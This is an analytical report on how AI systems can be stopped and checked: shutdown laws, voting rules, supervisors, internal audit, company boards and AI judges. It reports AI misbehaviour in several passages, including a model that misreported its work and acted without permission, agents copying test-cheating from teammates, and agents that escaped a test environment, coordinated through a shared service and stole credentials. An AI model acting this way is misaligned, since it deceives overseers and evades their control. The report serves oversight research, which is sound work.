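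No public authority can itself press the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system. The European Commission can require the same for general-purpose models and can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to a product that has been unsafe for months than to an agent that is currently emptying bank accounts.

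South Korea comes closer to an emergency power. The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and whoever receives the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Vietnam requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by repairing, suspending or recalling the system. State agencies there can also require suspension.

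None of the forty instruments coordinates a stop across several companies, and none in force covers the cloud servers, chips or electricity that an agent depends on. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or deployment, but not for halting a model that is already running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Their operators would have to maintain ways to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable particular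 abilities, and shut the model down completely.

The Department of Homeland Security could order such measures after certain incidents, for instance if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate, so a company might only have to disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model and its records, and let officials verify the result. Perez notes that the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

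The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to other parties. The July break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. In late November it was still in committee, but Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress.

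In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the shutdown power quickly enough to help in a cyberattack, and thinks misuse is more likely. Thierer also expects companies to do the minimum that the law requires and stop competing on safety.

The doubt about speed is reasonable, since officials would have to learn of an incident, consult other departments and then wait for the company to act. But the duty to maintain a shutdown capability could help even if the government never ordered a shutdown, because the company could use the capability on its own initiative. The second objection would be stronger if developers were already competing to offer better ways of halting a running model, but their published policies show little sign of that. The risk of misuse is harder to answer, and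 it depends a lot on how many people must agree to a shutdown.

### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose three people can call for a stop: the developer's head of safety, an outside supervisor and a government official. Each recognises a dangerous system 70% of the time and calls for a stop to a safe one 5% of the time. Their mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose three parties each catch 70% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If any one of them may stop a system, they catch 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, of dangerous systems, because all three would have to miss the danger. If two must agree, they catch 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78%. If all three must agree, they catch 0.7³, or 34%. The same calculations with 5% in place of 70% give the rate of false stops.

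| Rule | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one may stop | 97% | 14% |
| Two must agree | 78% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 34% | About 0.01% |

Requiring unanimity for a shutdown gives about half the protection of a single holder of shutdown authority acting alone. A government that requires more signatures on a shutdown order to encourage more careful decisions could easily make the public less safe.

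The choice between the first two rules depends on how common danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the three people review 1,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous. If any one of them may stop a system, they catch about 19 of the 20 and wrongly stop about 140 safe ones. If two must agree, they catch about 16 and wrongly stop seven. The first rule therefore prevents roughly four more dangerous releases but causes 133 more false stops, so it is the better choice if a missed danger is more than about 35 times as bad as a false stop. A missed danger seems likely to be that much worse than a two-week delay to a new model, but it may not be that much worse than wrongly shutting down software that a hospital is using.

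If all three people accept the same evaluation report without checking it, they will all make the same mistakes, and every voting rule will catch 70% of dangers and stop 5% of safe systems. Giving the outside supervisor separate access to the evidence may therefore matter more than the choice of voting rule.

### Why restarting may need a stricter rule

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to halt production without fear of punishment. They also describe the two-key rule for nuclear weapons, under which two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, too far apart for one person to reach both. It makes sense to let one person stop production but require two for a launch, because an unnecessary halt usually does limited damage and people can undo it, while some launches are irreversible, as is publishing a model's weights.

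Restarting a stopped system requires particular caution because the stop is evidence that the system is dangerous. In the example above, 2% of all systems are dangerous, compared with about 12% of those that at least one person has stopped. Most stops are still mistakes, so a permanent ban on restarting stopped systems would be foolish.

A lax restart rule can also undo a correct decision to shut a system down. Suppose the three people look at fresh evidence about a dangerous system, and each again recognises the danger 70% of the time. If any one of them can restart the system, it will be running again 66% of the time. If two must agree, this falls to 22%, and if all three must agree, to under 3%. Under the unanimous rule, a safe system would still be restarted at the first attempt 86% of the time.

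Aviation regulators followed this pattern with the Boeing 737 MAX, grounding it on preliminary evidence but requiring proof that the danger was gone before it could fly again. Perez recounts that China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the United States on 13 March, within days of the second crash and before investigators had established its cause. The US regulator lifted its order only in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had reviewed the repair and the pilots' training.

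The pattern does not hold when stopping is dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked locomotive and, following the railway's instructions, left it switched off. Its engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The train, which was carrying crude oil, rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. If an AI system is helping to run a power grid or a hospital, the first step should probably be to limit what it can do or switch to a backup. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

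Strict restart rules also conflict with a common protection against abuse, making emergency orders expire. Perez wants orders to lapse after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. If an order lapses, the system restarts without anyone having shown that it is safe. This may be acceptable for a service that many people already rely on, because it forces whoever ordered the stop to produce evidence. It makes less sense for an unreleased model, because a delay harms the public much less.

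Some researchers propose making shutdown the default. Chips could stop working unless someone regularly renewed their authorisation, so continuing to run the system would require a decision. This would prevent a shutdown from failing because nobody acted, but whoever controlled the renewals would have enormous power.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each leading developer host an independent team with the same access to information as an employee. A person on that team could block the developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. This person would not report to the chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them. A pooled fund would pay the team.

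Bank supervision is the model for the AI supervisor. Public money or a levy funds a bank supervisor, so a bank can't stop paying after a disagreement. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or withdraw the bank's licence. Supervisors rarely need their strongest powers, because banks know that ignoring a warning can lead to an order. The AI supervisor would similarly take a concern to a named manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline for each step.

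The arrangement could start as a contract before any law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that New York's banks once supervised each other this way. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and expelled those that failed, long before the United States had a central bank.

The proposal fills a gap in the evaluators' current agreements, but there is no direct evidence that it would work. Its four authors accept that their historical examples are illustrations, not proof. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a professional interest in the subject.

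The three blocking powers would also differ in strength. A supervisor can measure computing power fairly objectively, but ability is much more open to argument because the developer can dispute the test. The power over agents would apply when a manager asks to let them out, but in July OpenAI's agents left their test environment without permission. To stop that, a supervisor would have needed live monitoring and a way to halt agents already running.

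If the supervisor refuses a release only by letter, the developer's engineers can publish the model anyway and leave the legal dispute for later. A developer could instead set up its release system to require the supervisor's digital signature before publishing a model, much as a bank's software holds a payment until a second person approves it. The engineers could probably still find a way around this, but they would have to do so deliberately and would leave evidence.

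A contract is also weakest when it is most needed because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country. A developer that signed alone would risk falling behind its rivals. The researchers therefore suggest that the power to stop work should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, and that lasting supervision will need a law.

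### Misuse, sabotage and capture

A supervisor could misuse the power to stop an AI system, for example by delaying a release to extract an unrelated concession. A government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit these dangers with a short published list of actions the supervisor may block, rules on what evidence a stop requires, a fast right of appeal, and a public record of every override.

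Appeals offer limited protection against a shutdown. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the ban treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued a second one with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company that wins its appeal after a long delay may likewise have lost customers for good.

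Attackers could abuse a stop as well. In one documented case, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. Attackers can also try to disable a stop. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. The software that checks who is giving the order therefore needs to be separate from the agent, and staff should test the stop regularly to find faults before an emergency.

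Capture of the supervisor is slower and harder to notice. The supervisor's staff face the same pressures as auditors if the developer helps choose them or might hire them later. Exceptions to the supervisor's access can multiply until they cover everything important, or the contract can set the thresholds so high that no model reaches them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension.

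Even a supervisor with secure funding and legal powers may hesitate too long. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Closing a large bank can cause a panic, so a supervisor always has a reason to wait another week. A supervisor considering whether to halt an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would feel similar pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose requiring supervisors to record their decisions not to act and having someone else review them.

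## How far can a company separate these roles within itself?

Until an outside supervisor exists, only employees or board members of a leading AI developer can stop one of its releases. The three lines model is a standard way for banks and other large companies to divide internal checks among their staff, and AI developers could copy most of it.

The first line is the people whose work creates a risk and who manage it day to day. The second line is specialists who set limits on the risk, monitor it and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing what they claim and reports to the board.

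In the test-editing example, the engineers who chose the programming tasks are in the first line. The evaluators who measured the 8% and whoever set the 2% limit are in the second. An internal auditor would check that the evaluators tested the right checkpoint and that nobody changed the limit afterwards.

A safety researcher who trains the model to behave well belongs in the first line, despite the job title, because the model's behaviour is partly that researcher's own work. If the same researcher also runs the tests that decide whether the training succeeded, the company has only one line, even though its organisation chart shows two.

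Management can also rearrange the second line at any time. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in 2025 OpenAI put all its safety governance under an internal Safety Advisory Group and spread its work on catastrophic risks across several teams. The head of that work had left the role a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI had reassigned the previous head the July before, but it announced neither change. The advisory group's leaders serve one-year terms. This may bring in fresh views, but leaders who will soon need another job under the same executives have a reason not to upset them.

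### What would internal auditors do?

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was yet checking a developer's governance and controls as a whole. Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describes the choices a developer would face if it wanted internal auditors to do this.

An internal audit team would first have to decide what to audit. It could check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect the model's real behaviour, whether the logs and access controls around the model work, or, in a governance audit, who may approve a release and who can override them. Findings about models go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost the least and their findings stay current longest, but a company can pass one while its safeguards are failing. Equifax, a credit-reporting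 company, had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, yet it left known software flaws unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

The developer must also decide who does the auditing. Its own employees know the systems and can keep sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their employer's work impartially. An outside firm brings experience from other industries, but it needs access to a lot of sensitive information and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the developer consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent head of audit brings in specialists for particular jobs and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. The drawback is that people may lose track of who is responsible for a finding. Auditors recruited from the safety team would need a waiting period, or they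 would end up checking safeguards they had helped to design.

A developer can start internal audits without a complete audit department of its own. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Audits are harder to time in AI than in banking. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer audited annually would be on its third or fourth model since the previous audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits of the areas that change fastest, automatic monitoring where possible, and, after a surprise, a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks. Each extra audit takes time from the staff being audited, including the safety teams.

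### What the auditors can see

Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues think a developer might reasonably limit access to its most dangerous secrets, such as model weights, but they make clear that this would weaken the audit.

Suppose a policy requires the head of evaluations to sign off every release. An auditor who can read only policies and organisation charts can confirm that the rule exists. An auditor who can also read the release logs and interview staff may discover that the last three releases went out unsigned. Without incident records and interviews, auditors can judge only whether a safeguard is well designed. If the developer refuses technical access altogether, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

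The head of internal audit should report directly to the board, which approves the annual audit plan. This protects auditors from the managers they examine, provided the board also hires and fires the head of audit. The company still pays the auditors, so their financial independence is partial at best under the three-part test. They also have no stop authority. If they find that the developer broke its own 2% limit, they can tell the board, and the outcome then depends on who its members are and what they want.

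The case for internal audit at AI developers relies on experience in other industries, since nobody has compared developers that have it with developers that don't. Internal audit is fairly cheap, and a company can't object that it would reveal secrets to outsiders, because the auditors are its own employees.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with authority over releases. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, it included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until its concerns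 have been dealt with.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also serve a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by appointing its directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the change, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that safety and security decisions need the Foundation's approval and that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. In a review, Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making such decisions.

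These terms come from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so OpenAI can't quietly drop them. That gives the committee some of the protection that a safety department lacks. But the Foundation and the company share most of their directors. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings. Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

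*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation still sat on the company's board in June 2026. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that Sam Altman had selected the current board. A director who has supported a launch date for the company may find it hard to reassess that launch afresh for the Foundation.

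### Has anyone at OpenAI stopped a release?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

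The cancellation is good evidence that internal checks can stop a product a company wants to sell. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to drop a new model. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had also temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models after recent security problems.

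The reports don't identify who made the final decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The Safety and Security Committee may have made it, or Jain's managers may have agreed with the test results and cancelled the release themselves. Outsiders therefore still don't know whether the committee has ever used its power against management's wishes.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed to have five members with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic says that the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, and that it pays them only for their work.

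Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Control over board seats also doesn't give it a direct veto on releases. If Amodei insisted on releasing a model, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to overrule or dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would. This could take weeks, while publishing a model can take minutes, so the trust's power probably works better as a threat than as a way to stop an imminent release.

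The filing gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost all other shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, through a single share held by a company they own together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use that share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four founders can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined.

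The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic founder or executive. But Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, will sit on the committee that nominates directors, so an executive the board supervises will help choose candidates for it.

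The table compares the checkers at both companies.

| Checker | Who chooses or can remove them | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal evaluation team | Management | Reports results to the people who decide |
| Internal audit | Ideally the board | None; reports to the board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Can delay or halt it |
| Anthropic's board | The trust elects the majority; the founders' share decides the rest | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
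| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose their successors | None directly; elects most of the board |

The last row omits an important limit on the trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees get special voting shares for this kind of decision, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for a long time, and the trust to take over only after enough of them have left.

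### Should anyone be able to remove the guardians?

It seems odd to let people remove their own supervisor. Fried and Reiter study the opposite problem in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, warning that guardians whom nobody can easily remove may harm both investors and the mission they are supposed to protect.

The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would end the company's licence in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later split off its ice cream business.

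OpenAI had a similar experience in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that many of them held valuable shares in OpenAI. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Fried told Gioino that the board members who cared about safety had lost their seats and any later influence they might have had.

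Fried therefore preferred Anthropic's arrangement. When Gioino wrote in June, it allowed a large enough majority of investors to abolish the trust. Guardians who know they can lose their jobs will push the company in their direction, but not too far. Without such a limit, the company may find a cruder way to get rid of them.

This is a reasonable argument about ordinary disagreements, such as whether to spend another month on testing, but it is much weaker for the rare decision that matters most. If a model were dangerous and worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the people with the power to remove the trustees would have the strongest reason to do so, and trustees who expected this might not object. Fried and Reiter's evidence is limited, because only three companies have ever had guardians like these and Anthropic's haven't yet faced a serious test.

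Both failures show that the right to make a decision is of limited use if other people can make that decision too difficult to uphold. Staff whose savings depend on the next launch are not neutral in such a dispute.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

The same staff are often the first to learn that something is wrong. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

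Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, and did not tell him what he had said wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

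Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. She did not give METR as the reason for her own dismissal.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published details of the breach.

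Outsiders can't tell who is right. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. One reason is OpenAI's history. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, says the company used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to its board. But Mowshowitz accepts that a company with a good reason for dismissing someone may have legal and practical grounds for keeping that reason private.

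The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI replied that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR was one of the four organisations in the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November.

### Why protecting staff matters

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

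A small drop in employees' confidence about reporting problems can make the board much less likely to hear about them. Suppose 20 employees know that a manager raised a safety limit after seeing a bad result, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it to the board. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If a colleague's dismissal reduces each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. The board has the same powers in both cases, but in the second it will probably never hear about the problem.

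Formal separation gives checkers the right to ask questions, and staff who are protected from retaliation can tell them what to ask. A developer could start by writing down its rules on contact with evaluators and letting employees reach the board without going through their managers. It could also have independent directors review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an outside evaluator.

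An employee who had leaked secrets could abuse that last protection by raising a safety concern to avoid dismissal. But directors could review the evidence in confidence, including evidence the company would never publish. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They had already lost their jobs by then. OpenAI's statement refers only to an internal investigation, so the remaining staff have little reason to think that anyone independent of management reviewed the decision.

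### Mistakes, haste and decisions from the top

A company that separates these roles internally should catch many honest mistakes. An internal auditor who compared policies with logs might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers well before eleven months had passed. Internal checks can also help prevent haste, at least when senior managers are willing to listen. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, but it was a fairly easy case because Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace of AI development that same month, so the evaluators may not have faced any opposition.

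Internal checks offer much less protection against a decision by the executives who run the company. The evaluators work for those executives. Internal auditors can report directly to the board, but the board may agree with the executives or depend on them for information. Protection for staff also helps less, because fewer people need to know. If only two employees know about a secret plan, the chance that either reports it is 19% in the example above, and 4% after the dismissal. An executive who gives the work to AI systems may not need to tell any employees.

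A board that does find out still has to enforce its decision. At Anthropic, the founders would need employees' support to overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly every employee sided with the chief executive within days.

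## Can AI systems serve as independent checkers?

Any check inside a company depends on someone reading the evidence, and leading developers now produce far more of it than their staff can read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word). If the average transcript had two million tokens, one person working full time would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents.

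The other reason to use AI as a checker is speed. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the agent can take it. A person could review these actions for one agent but could hardly keep up with a thousand agents working overnight.

Whoever runs an AI checker writes its instructions, sets the threshold for an alarm, and can run it again if the first answer is inconvenient. A developer that checks one of its models with another therefore gains no managerial or financial independence, even though the checker owns no shares in the developer and has no career to protect. The developer may gain some technical independence, provided the two models don't tend to make the same mistakes.

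### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Knight and Leveson found that programmers working separately still made some of the same mistakes. Language models that grade other models' work seem to have this problem too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families, each a set of related models from one developer. In the main experiment, the judges decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

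Each of the nine judges was wrong about a third of the time. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single judge. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been related only because some pairs were harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

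Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar judges doesn't help much, because the result can't exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the equivalent number of independent votes, to 1.9.

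Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, nine AI judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. People did better, and Kohli estimates that a panel of ten was worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. The tasks were all multiple-choice, so judges' errors might overlap more or less when they look for sabotage in code.

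Other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping were equivalent to about 2.6, although the panel outperformed each of its judges alone.

Models' mistakes also seem to become more similar as the models become more capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in a separate set of several hundred models. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has publicly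 described a connection between the models.

### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge may also score models too highly when they resemble it. Goel and colleagues' measure of resemblance starts with how often two models are both right or both wrong on a question. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and a perfect match, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

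Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, but the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. These results are correlations, and proving that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

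*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a cause, because the researchers controlled the training. Developers often train new models on answers written by an existing model. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students' answers against each other.

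Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so GPT-4o's bias is 20%. Li and colleagues average this bias over the two judges in each pair. The table shows their results for one type of student, with judges and training data from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families.

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Average bias |
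| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias isn't universal, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none when paired with each other. Where the bias does exist, it is hard to spot. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, they did no better than guessing. The answers did carry traces of their origin, because a simple classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from style, since rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%.

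An outside evaluator therefore can't avoid this bias just by choosing a judge from another company, because the developer may have trained its model on that company's output. The evaluator may not know whether the developer did this, which is another reason for evaluators to see records of where the training data came from.

### How cheating spreads between agents

AI systems that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade working around the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

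Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, which an automatic system marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer that tested this model one agent at a time would be badly misled about how it behaves in a team.

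An AI reviewer can catch nearly all cheating and still not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, a reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where agents could still see a method that passed the faulty test, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) went on to cheat.

The effect of warnings depended heavily on their timing. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat that was not marked as accepted or rejected in the record, 20% of agents cheated. When the cheat was already marked as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

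The 94% figure comes from one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid studied agents doing the work and did not test reviewers, though it seems plausible that an AI reviewer would become more lenient after seeing other reviewers approve cheats.

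### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had seen agents collaborating to get around restrictions well before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training could not reach files it needed for its task. It tried and failed to get them through a shared service that supplied software packages, and left a file behind. Within days, other agents were using the service to leave each other notes. Later that month, some reached the internet.

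| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | They did not recognise its wider significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
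| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline and fixed known flaws, then resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off access and announced the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI recognised its own agents and stopped the evaluation |

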